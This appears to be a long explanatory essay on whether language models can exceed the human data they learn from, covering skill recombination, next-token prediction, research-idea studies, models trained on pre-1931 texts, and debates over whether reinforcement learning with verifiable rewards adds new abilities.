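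Skill selection can work even when people share misconceptions, as long as those who know a subject write most of the text about it. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 20% of the time in the other's. On a test split evenly between the fields, both score 55%. If each writes 90% of the text about their own field and the other writes the rest, a model that gives answers in proportion to how often they appear in the text is right $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.2=83\%$ of the time in both fields, without needing a low temperature. Proposition 1 does not rule this out, because it assumes every expert is equally likely to answer every question.

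For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model at temperature 1 can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0$$

Here $r_x(f_a)$ is how well expert $a$ does on question $x$, and $g(a\mid x)$ is the share of the text on that question that $a$ wrote. The inequality means that the better experts on a question tend to write more of the text about it. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because if $a$ were better than the other experts on every question and also wrote more about every question, the inequality would hold but $a$ would still beat the model.

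In the matching experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the graph, concentrated in certain topics. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough experts and they mostly kept to what they knew. But even the least disciplined experts wrote down facts on a topic they knew nothing about only a fifth as often as facts on a topic they had mastered. Whether people online show that much restraint surely varies by subject, since far more amateurs write about nutrition than about algebraic topology.

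Skill generalisation is the only one of the three in which no expert knows the answer, as with the diagnosis that needed both a dermatologist and a cardiologist. One expert might know which company a woman works for, and another which city the company is in, so neither knows which city she works in. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on six million paragraphs of single facts, along with up to 80,000 sentences that joined two facts known to the same expert. They then asked it to join facts when no expert knew both.

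The model recalled the single facts almost perfectly but joined them correctly only 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of joined examples in training. The proposed explanation is that training favors simple solutions, and as the number of examples grows, a general rule for joining facts becomes simpler than memorizing every pair. Rewording the single facts in varied ways raised the score to 37%. Letting the model write down the intermediate fact before answering raised it to over 60%. Once the model has written the company's name, some expert could answer the remaining question, so the problem becomes one of selection.

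In that last result, the model already had both facts but lacked a reliable way to use one to look up the other without writing anything down. Writing out a few extra words of working helped more than any change to the training data that the researchers tried. Joining two known facts is still a small achievement, and Abreu and colleagues note that their framework leaves out "skill discovery". Whether models can combine skills that no text combines is a harder question.

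### When predicting a text is harder than writing it

A model can do better than the experts it imitates by pooling what they wrote. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that the training task itself can also demand more ability than the writers had. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the list chose 89 and 97, multiplied them, and wrote 8,633 first. A model that reads from left to right has to predict 89 after seeing 8,633, so it must factor the number, which is harder than multiplying. Computers can easily multiply primes hundreds of digits long, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the product on ordinary machines.

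People also could not have predicted much of what they write down. Yudkowsky's examples include news reports and the results sections of scientific papers. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a later web page by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the example of Tycho Brahe, who recorded the position of Mars night after night but never found the law behind its motion. A model that had to predict each entry in his journal would do better the more it understood about planetary orbits, whatever Brahe believed about them. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) makes the same point with doctors who write case histories of a disease that none of them understands. The doctors have no theory for a model to copy, but their notes record which patients later developed a fever.

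This goes further than denoising. A vote among the doctors' opinions would be worthless, but the notes also record outcomes, which can contain a pattern that nobody has noticed. Similarly, *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* points out that the internet contains games between chess engines. A model could lower its loss by learning to play like an engine, even though people posted the games. "Human data" in this sense includes a good deal of data about the world that people only recorded or posted.

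The argument establishes that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, but not that any model gets past that level. A critic in the discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that human brains also predict their sensory input, and that doing this perfectly would be as hard as predicting text perfectly. The critic therefore saw little sense in Yudkowsky's claim that the model's task is harder than being human. Yudkowsky replied that he was rebutting only the claim that training on human text can't make a model smarter than the text. Methodical critics and supporters both seem to accept that narrower point, but they disagree about how much of the possible improvement real networks achieve.

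A model may not learn a law that improves its predictions only slightly. Johannes Kepler gave up a circular orbit for Mars because it missed some of Brahe's positions by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the Moon's width. A model that used the circular orbit would get a slightly higher penalty on a few digits, while its training data would contain trillions of other tokens where it could improve more easily. It might also predict the positions well without learning the law. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a note that language models trained on orbital trajectories have failed to apply Newtonian mechanics, and they claim only that surpassing people is possible in principle.

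People can also guess the next token, so they can be compared directly with language models. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), 60 participants guessed the next token in passages of web text and saw the right answer after each guess. Over some 18,500 guesses, they were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, was right 56% of the time, and even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Seven people who each made more than 500 guesses, over roughly five hours, did no better than the rest.

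So models can predict text better than people can, and small models were already doing so years ago. But those models were far worse than people at answering questions or writing programs, which shows that a model can be superhuman at prediction and still reason poorly. Part of their advantage in prediction may have been trivial. It shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, perhaps because people are unused to guessing fragments or know less about how often rare names occur. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that the models' broader general knowledge may also explain part of the advantage, and that a good next-token predictor may still plan badly.

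In training, a model predicts the next token of a human text, but in use it continues from its own output. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post, following an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, predicted that mistakes would therefore build up. If a model analysing a chess game wrongly writes that the queen has been captured, it goes on as if that were true. The ChessFormer models are some evidence that this need not prevent a model from playing well, since they played whole games continuing from their own earlier moves and still surpassed the players they imitated.

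Even a model with superhuman ability might not show it. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who knows someone well enough to play that person's mistakes. The audience can't tell that she is less error-prone than her character. Similarly, a model that accurately continues a mediocre essay will keep it mediocre. One remedy is to label the training examples by quality and then ask the model for output with a high score. Zhang and colleagues mention that an earlier system, Decision Transformer, could outperform the best example in its training data when prompted this way.

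A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* went further and proposed prompting a future model with the words "Here is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis" and a claim that experts had verified it, then letting the model continue. The Riemann hypothesis is an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Plenty of documents claim to prove it, and as far as anyone knows all of them are wrong, so a model that predicted such documents accurately would most likely write another failed proof.

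## How far recombination reaches, and whether models form new concepts

A model that joins two facts has recombined its sources, even if no single expert knew both. Coming up with an idea like gravity seems to take something more. The British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity that help explain the difference. *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a pun or an analogy does. *Exploratory* creativity works within a set of rules, such as those of chess, and finds things that the rules allow but nobody has reached. *Transformational* creativity changes the rules, so that people can have thoughts they could not have had before. *Creativity in Machine Learning*, from the van der Schaar Lab at Cambridge, applies these distinctions to AI and suggests that today's models can recombine ideas and search deeply for solutions to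 a given problem, but struggle to change how the problem is posed.

The boundaries on this scale are imprecise. Hyperbolic geometry looks transformational because it dropped Euclid's rule about parallels, but a mathematician used to swapping axioms might call it exploration of a larger space. The mathematical results of 2026 are easier to classify, since a proof from accepted axioms is exploratory even if it is surprising.

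### Choosing among combinations

Even combinational creativity has an enormous range. The numbers of pairs and triples that 10,000 ideas can form are

$$\binom{10{,}000}{2}=49{,}995{,}000 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \binom{10{,}000}{3}=166{,}616{,}670{,}000$$

Someone who considered each combination for one minute, without sleeping, would need 95 years for the pairs and about 317,000 years for the triples. People have therefore examined almost none of the triples, so a system that recombines ideas has plenty left to find. But nearly all of the triples are worthless, and the hard part is knowing which combinations deserve attention.

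Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed in 1986 that valuable combinations can lie unnoticed in published work. Medical papers on Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold narrows the small arteries of the fingers and cuts off blood flow, reported that patients tended to have unusually viscous blood. Papers on fish oil reported that it made blood less viscous and blood vessels less prone to narrow. The two groups of papers did not cite each other. Swanson combined their findings and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. In 1989 DiGiacomo and colleagues reported a small controlled trial in which fish oil delayed attacks in the cold for patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, but not for the others.

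The published record implied the hypothesis, and Swanson reached it without a laboratory. Testing it required new observation, and in the trial it held for only some patients. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) credits his work as the source of the idea that recombining published evidence can anticipate later findings.

A computer program can apply Swanson's pattern by proposing a link between A and C whenever one set of papers links A to B and another links B to C. But if a disease has 100 known features and each feature has 100 known influences, the program will propose up to 10,000 treatments for that disease. Swanson was useful because he picked one worth testing in a trial.

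### Tests of combining skills

*Skill-Mix* (2023) tests whether language models can make new combinations by asking for random ones. It picks $k$ skills from a list of $N$ language skills, such as using a metaphor or committing a particular fallacy, and asks the model for a short text that uses them all. The number of possible sets grows roughly as $N^k$, so even a modest $k$ requires texts unlike anything in the training data. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills at once. *Skill-Mix* takes this as a sign that the model was going beyond the behaviour of a "stochastic parrot".

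With 100 skills there are about 75 million sets of five, and asking for each set on 100 different topics makes 7.5 billion requests. A training set of 10 trillion tokens has room for more paragraphs than that, so the number of combinations alone is not enough to support the argument. The argument also assumes that few paragraphs use five of the listed skills at once on the requested topic. This is plausible, but such paragraphs are harder to count.

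*Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) controlled which skill combinations smaller models saw during fine-tuning. It fine-tuned them on texts that combined at most three skills, then asked them for texts that combined four or five. The models improved at these larger combinations and at combining skills held out of the fine-tuning, so they had learned something general about combining skills. Both tests check only whether a text uses the skills, and a text can do that without containing a worthwhile idea.

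Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Roll the dice & look before you leap* that next-token prediction is a poor way to learn to find the connection that makes a joke or a piece of research work. The writer of a joke, for example, often thinks of the double meaning first and builds the set-up around it, but the set-up comes first on the page. During training, a model is given the real set-up and only has to predict the punchline, which is much easier than choosing a set-up that will lead to one.

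Nagarajan and colleagues tested this on small artificial tasks. Some required finding new connections in an abstract network of facts, and others required constructing new patterns that obeyed given rules. Models trained on next-token prediction memorised too much of their training data. Methods that learn to produce several tokens together gave more varied and original output. Adding random noise to the model's input worked about as well as raising the temperature of its output, or better.

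These results count against a training method rather than against learning from human data, since the competing methods learned from the same examples. They may also matter less for current systems, which often write out long reasoning before they answer. A model that can try several double meanings in its notes doesn't have to settle on one before starting the joke. Similarly, the models Abreu and colleagues tested combined facts better when they could write down the intermediate fact.

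### Research ideas, rated and then carried out

Artificial tasks do not involve judging whether an idea is good. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked specialists in language technology to write research ideas and had a language model write others on the same topics. Expert reviewers, who did not know which were which, rated the model's ideas as more novel than the specialists' and perhaps slightly less feasible. Most of the specialists came up with an idea for the study instead of submitting their best one, so the study did not compare the model with experts at their best.

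Si and colleagues then tested whether the ideas worked. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), they recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea to carry out and write up as a short paper. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project. When reviewers rated the finished projects, scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's original lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

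A proposal can seem novel when nobody has tried it, possibly because it doesn't work. The specialist reviewers could not distinguish such proposals from promising ones on paper. The ideas came from a 2024 model, and a newer one may choose better, but the gap between a proposal's appeal and its results would affect any study that only collects ratings.

Si and colleagues also found that only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas their system generated on each topic were distinct. *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang and colleagues (2025), found a similar lack of variety across models from different companies. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each at temperature 1, and nearly all the answers fell into two groups, a larger one describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver.

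If a model keeps returning to the same few attempts, asking it a million times does not yield a million different ones, which weakens the hope that it could search billions of combinations by brute force. Asking a competitor's model may not help much either. The van der Schaar Lab cites growing evidence that using AI tools goes along with a narrower range of scientific inquiry. The lab adds that incentives may explain much of this, because researchers move towards problems with plenty of data, where AI works best.

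### A model that predicts orbits without gravity

In all these tests, the model is given the concepts and has to combine them. A harder question is whether a model can form a concept that never appears in its data. Yudkowsky and Soares argued that the more a model understood about orbits, the better it would predict the next entry in Tycho Brahe's records. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with simulated planets.

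They generated 10 million sequences, each recording the positions of the planets in a randomly chosen solar system at regular intervals. A network with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. ($R^2$ measures how much of the variation a prediction accounts for, and 1 is a perfect score.)

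To find out whether the network had also learned Newton's mechanics, the researchers trained it further on a small number of examples of a new task, which was to give the gravitational force on each planet. A learner that already works with forces should need few examples. For our own solar system they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the network's other answers were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's law is

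$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its sun and $r$ is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems the program found $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which makes no physical sense, and for four other samples it found four other formulas. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a collection of rules of thumb.

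They found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks trained to predict moves almost always chose legal ones. When the researchers trained one to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board with the same legal moves as the real one, so it had learned as much about the board as it needed to predict moves.

This suggests another reading of the orbit result, because predicting an orbit does not require a theory of gravity. Kepler predicted planetary positions from ellipses, with no correct theory of force. Newton also had other evidence to explain, including falling bodies on Earth, and one law explained all of it. The test required the force on a planet, which depends partly on the planet's own mass. That mass hardly affects the planet's path, so the network could learn little about it from the recorded positions.

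In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure by changing the network. Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the network began with no information that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001. Its internal map of space stayed poor, and without distances it could hardly compute a force that depends on them. Liu and colleagues gave their networks plain coordinates instead, and added noise to the inputs during training to keep small errors from building up.

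The networks still did not learn forces well until the researchers also limited how far back they could look. The reason is visible in a standard approximation for moving bodies:

$$\vec r_{i+1} \approx 2\vec r_i - \vec r_{i-1} + \vec a_i\,\Delta t^2$$

The next position depends on the last two positions and the acceleration $\vec a_i$, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that sees only two positions has to work out the acceleration. One that sees a hundred can fit an ellipse and follow the curve. Liu and colleagues checked which quantities they could read off from the networks' internal activity with a simple linear formula:

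| Positions visible to the network | Accuracy for forces ($R^2$) | Accuracy for the ellipse's shape ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

So a general-purpose network can come to represent force without any mention of force in its data. But the researchers got this result by showing the network only two positions, a limit they chose because they knew the form of Newton's equation. Networks that saw more positions represented ellipses instead and predicted orbits more accurately, so a developer who cared only about prediction would have kept those. The researchers also found forces because they were looking for them, and they acknowledge that their method requires knowing in advance what to look for and that the network does not output a law. The test would therefore miss a concept that no physicist has.

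### Whether Einstein's leap was in the data

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as an example of a discovery that prediction would not have produced. He distinguishes abduction (inventing an explanation) from induction (finding patterns in data) and deduction (deriving consequences from assumptions). He concedes that a language model can pick the most likely explanation from known candidates, as a doctor does with a set of symptoms, but thinks it can't invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words.

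The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* sets out Zahavy's historical argument. Models learn by reducing their errors, and Newton's theory made almost none. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an unseen planet they called Vulcan. A system trained only to reduce errors would have added the planet too. Einstein instead imagined a man in free fall who no longer feels his own weight, and concluded that gravity and acceleration cannot be told apart inside a closed lift. Zahavy thinks Einstein reached this idea by simulating a bodily experience, which text does not provide.

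Comparing existing theories can also reveal errors, though. Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light, while in Newton's theory gravity acts instantly at any distance. This conflict implied that something was wrong before anyone made a new measurement. Physicists also couldn't explain why the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity acts on, although experiments had confirmed this with great precision. Neither fact supplies the new theory, but a system that checked theories against each other would have had a reason to look for one.

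Zahavy grants that a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's starting assumptions. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would count success as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. But Einstein had published the equivalence of gravity and acceleration in 1907, so that conceptual leap would already be in the training data. A system that passed would have done difficult mathematics without having to make the leap itself. A cut-off of 1906 would be a better test of whether it could.

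Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, propose a broader version, in which a system has to rediscover a known breakthrough independently.

### Models trained only on old texts

The difficulty in any such test is keeping the answer out. Telling a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date does not reliably work, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns. *Historical Backtesting* can control which papers a system looks up, but treats what the model's weights already contain as an unsolved threat. Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old texts. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, introduced one called TypewriterLM and compared it with others on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions with multiple-choice answers, where guessing scores about 25%:

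| Model | Period of its texts | Parameters (billions) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1800–1875 | 1.2 | 30.3 |
| GPT-1900 | to 1900 | 3.3 | 36.7 |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 | 43.3 |
| Talkie | to 1930 | 13 | 55.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | to 2019 | 1.6 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | to 2025 | 4 | 77.4 |

Talkie, the largest of the old-text models, does slightly better than GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with an eighth of its parameters. It trails modern models partly because some test questions assume modern knowledge. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) compared it with a model of the same design trained on web text, and removing those questions roughly halved the gap. Bad scans hurt performance more. In their experiments, a model trained on raw machine transcriptions of old pages learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same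 pages, and simple cleaning raised that to 70%.

Levine and colleagues ran a small test of whether models can go beyond their training data. They gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few example programs in Python, a programming language from 1991, and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved only problems that needed one line or a small change to an example. In the best case, Talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. That takes some grasp of how to undo an operation, in a notation absent from its training data. Levine and colleagues also suggest testing such models on inventions made after their cut-off, such as the helicopter and xerography, but they report no results.

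They call such models free of contamination by construction, but this is hard to achieve. Talkie, their own example, has learned some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. TimeCapsuleLLM, a student's hobby project according to Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s*, sometimes produces the words "Digitized by Google". Later text gets into the training data through library stamps, misdated texts, and modern introductions and footnotes in old books.

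Further training lets in more knowledge from modern sources. While Talkie learned to converse, one modern Claude model judged its answers and another took part in practice conversations with it. Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM. They restricted each training answer to words from the old passage it was based on, plus a short list of function words, though a modern model still wrote some of the questions.

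To check the cut-off, Luo and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to descriptions of events from 1700 to 2025. The models trained on old text gave lower probabilities to events after their cut-off, while a modern model's probabilities stayed fairly level. This is good evidence that the cut-off holds on average, but it can't rule out a stray footnote about curved space, which would be enough to spoil a test of discovery. The person asking can also leak the answer, since a question about a man in a falling lift already contains Einstein's idea.

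A failure would be just as hard to interpret. TypewriterLM learned from 54 billion tokens and Talkie from 260 billion. Levine and colleagues think that well over a trillion tokens of old text should be enough to match the original ChatGPT, which is far behind today's leading models. Scientific papers made up 0.13% of TypewriterLM's training text, which was in English, while Einstein published in German. If a model of the same size trained on modern text can't work through general relativity even after reading about it, the old model's failure reflects its size rather than what old texts contain. These models are still too weak to settle the argument about the 1633 library either way.

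A cheaper approach is to test a modern model on historical episodes with the names disguised. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a model with 20 billion parameters pairs of rival explanations and asked which one reinterpreted the evidence, as Einstein did when he kept Hendrik Lorentz's equations but dropped the ether. The test used three historical episodes and two constructed ones, with twelve trials of each. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names, but 48% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, when every name was replaced. The paper concludes that the model seemed to be recalling the answers rather than judging the explanations.

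On Einstein and Lorentz, the model was right every time, even with the names disguised, so it either judged correctly or recognised the physics without them. On the constructed episodes, disguising the names cut its score from 83% to 25%. There was presumably no history of these episodes for it to remember, so names must also help in some other way. The test repeated five questions twelve times each, so the sixty answers are closer to five pieces of evidence than to sixty.

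## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only sharpens existing ones

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) adds the evaluation that Sutton finds missing from generative AI. But the solutions it evaluates still come from a model that learned from human data, and it cannot reward a solution that the model never writes. Since 2025, researchers have argued about how much this limits the abilities RLVR can add.

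### One round of training

In each round, the model writes a group of attempts at a problem and the verifier gives each one a reward $r$ of 1 or 0. The most common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then computes each attempt's advantage over its group:

$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean of the group's rewards}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

In the earlier example, where two of eight programs passed their tests, the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one, with a greater effect the further the advantage is from zero. The updated model then writes the next round of attempts.

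*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report by the chip company NVIDIA, gives the settings of one long training run. The model made sixteen attempts at each problem, at a temperature of 1.2 to keep them varied. Within a round, the reward stopped pushing a token's probability up once it had risen by 40%. Increases of 40% compound quickly, so a token that the reward favoured every time could go from a probability of 1% to more than 50% in twelve rounds.

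### What pass@k measures

Researchers usually test for new abilities with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem on average once in 100 attempts has a pass@1 of 1% on that problem. Its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is $1-0.99^{256}$, or about 92%. If training raises its pass@1 to 90%, the model has become much more reliable, but anyone willing to check 256 attempts could usually have found a solution before training. A gain in pass@1 may therefore come from an ability the model already had.

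Training can even improve pass@1 while reducing the number of problems a model can solve. Say the base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, solves each of two problems 1% of the time. After training it solves one of them 90% of the time and the other never:

| | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1% | 92% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% |

Nearly everyone would rather use the trained model, but a mathematician who has a fast proof checker and can run a great many attempts might prefer the base model.

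### The support argument

A model's support is the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. RLVR rewards only outputs that the model has sampled, and a model cannot sample anything outside its support. According to this argument, training can shift probability within the support but cannot add to it, so the base model limits what the trained model can do.

Taken literally, a limit to texts in a model's support, meaning those it has a nonzero chance of producing, excludes nothing. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that the final step of a language model's computation gives every token a positive probability, so every text of finite length is already in its support. That includes a correct proof of any provable theorem, if it fits within the length limit. But a model that picked tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce a given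 twenty-token sentence about once in $10^{94}$ attempts, too rarely to count as an ability in practice. Wu and colleagues therefore count a problem as within a model's reach only if the model solves it within a set number of attempts.

In practice, a model learns nothing from a very hard problem when none of its sampled attempts succeed. Under the formula for the advantage in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026), if every attempt in a group fails, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the weights. With sixteen attempts per group, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time produces at least one success in 15% of groups, while one that it solves once in a million attempts does so in about one group in 60,000.

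Reinforcement learning on one problem also changes how a model handles others. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and the model gets each step right half the time. It would complete the solution about once in $10^{15}$ attempts, so in practice it would never be rewarded for doing so. But it would complete a five-step problem of the same kind about once in 32 attempts, often enough to learn from. If practice on short problems raises its reliability to 95% a step, it will complete the 50-step solution about 8% of the time, even though it was never rewarded for a long one. Getting better at steps it could already do sometimes would then let the model reach a solution that was out of reach in practice. This works only if the long problem needs the same kinds of steps as the short ones, so the dispute is largely about how much practice on short problems helps with long ones.

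### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared openly available models, with up to 32 billion parameters, before and after RLVR. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark, and the pattern was much the same in programming and in problems with pictures. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems the model solved in one attempt rose from 26% to 43%, while the share it solved within 256 attempts steadily fell.

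Lucky guesses could explain part of the result in mathematics. Answers in the AIME, an American school competition that these studies often use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand. Of the 25 grade-school problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, 24 had at least one sound derivation. On the AIME, five of six problems did, leaving out an ambiguous case.

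*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reaches a different conclusion by counting an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. By that measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters outperformed its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Much of the base models' advantage in mathematics may therefore come from right answers with wrong reasoning. Guessing is a poor explanation for the programming results, though, because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

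Yue and colleagues also argue that the trained models' solutions were already present in the base models. They measured the perplexity of those solutions under a base model, which is calculated from the average negative log-probability of the tokens and is lower for text the model is more likely to write. The trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity as those the base model tended to write itself. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of pass@k because it covers only two problems, and because an average over thousands of tokens can hide low probabilities on a few decisive ones. If the base model gives ten crucial tokens in a 5,000-token solution a probability of one in a thousand each, and every other token a probability of 1, the solution's perplexity is 1.01, just above the minimum of 1, yet the base model would write it only once in $10^{30}$ attempts.

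Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger model, did widen the range of problems a model could solve. The distilled model that Yue and colleagues tested solved considerably more problems than its base model, however many attempts both had. But distillation can only pass on solutions that the stronger model already has, so it spreads abilities rather than creating them.

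### Prolonged training

Most of the training runs in these comparisons were short, and NVIDIA researchers argued that longer ones would give a different result. They called their method prolonged reinforcement learning, or ProRL. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) summarises their claim that ProRL can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model fails to solve even with extensive sampling.

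The main obstacle to long training is that the model's attempts become too similar. GRPO learns from differences within a group of attempts, so it has little to learn from once nearly all of them take the same approach. In the run that *Scaling Up RL* describes, a higher temperature only delayed this. A small penalty for drifting away from an earlier copy of the model worked better, but eventually it held back useful changes too, so the researchers periodically replaced the earlier copy with a recent one. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 16,000 GPU-hours on some 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. Pass@1 rose by about 15 percentage points in mathematics and 55 in logic puzzles. These gains in pass@1 do not show whether the model can solve anything that was previously out of reach.

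Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, ran that comparison on about 3,400 questions, mostly with thousands of attempts at each. The later of two ProRL models solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, and failed to solve 175 that the base model did. Logic puzzles show how different the comparison can look with one attempt and with many:

| Puzzle | Attempts | Base model (%) | ProRL model (%) |
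|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring a graph | 1 | 12 | 96 |
| Colouring a graph | 2,048 | 100 | 100 |
| Counting legs | 1 | 4 | 28 |
| Counting legs | 1,024 | 40 | 30 |

On a few other puzzles, including a harder version of graph colouring, an earlier ProRL model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested. ProRL's claim therefore has some support, but the gains are few and most are outside mathematics. The same model may solve a very hard question in one run and miss it in the next, so chance could account for some of the 48 gains. Chance is much less likely to explain why losses outnumbered gains by more than three to one.

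The losses do not seem to be an unavoidable result of learning from those problems. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned another model on a mathematics dataset, the number of problems it could solve within 256 attempts held steady or rose on all six benchmarks. Reinforcement learning on the same dataset reduced that number on four of the six.

### Where pretraining leaves room

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what these models were pretrained on, so it is hard to say whether an ability is new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided the problem by training small models, with 100 million parameters, from scratch on data they had generated themselves. (This is Xiang Yue, not the Yang Yue of the earlier study.) The data consisted of arithmetic word problems about subjects such as the animals in a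 zoo. They measured a problem's difficulty by the number of operations it took, and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then applied GRPO to problems from one of several difficulty ranges and measured pass@128. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128, as in Yang Yue's study. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which was just beyond the pretraining range but still within what the base model could sometimes solve. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved, gave less consistent gains. Training on 11 to 14 operations also improved results on problems with 15 to 20, as one would expect if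 reliability on shorter problems carries over to longer ones.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue call the productive range the model's "edge of competence", meaning problems it usually fails but occasionally solves over many attempts. They argue that the two sides of the dispute tested different ranges. Standard mathematics and programming benchmarks resemble material that pretraining covers heavily, so reinforcement learning can add little to what a base model achieves with enough attempts. The studies that found new abilities mostly used artificial puzzles that are rare in pretraining data.

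Another of their experiments shows that the success of reinforcement learning depends on the pretraining data. The researchers varied how often the simplest word problems in a new setting appeared in pretraining. When these problems made up 0.1% of the data or less, later reinforcement learning failed in that setting. When they made up 1%, it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations. This suggests that a model needs some pretraining examples to build on, though it may need very few.

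The experiment is good evidence that both results can be true at once. It is less informative about discovery, because the harder problems are longer chains of the same familiar operations.

### Whether models learn to combine skills

A new ability may require combining skills that the model has only used separately. *OMEGA* (2025) took pairs of mathematical skills, trained models on each skill separately by reinforcement learning, and then tested them on problems that needed both. The models often scored above 69% on the separate skills but in almost all cases failed to combine them. On problems that needed an unfamiliar strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

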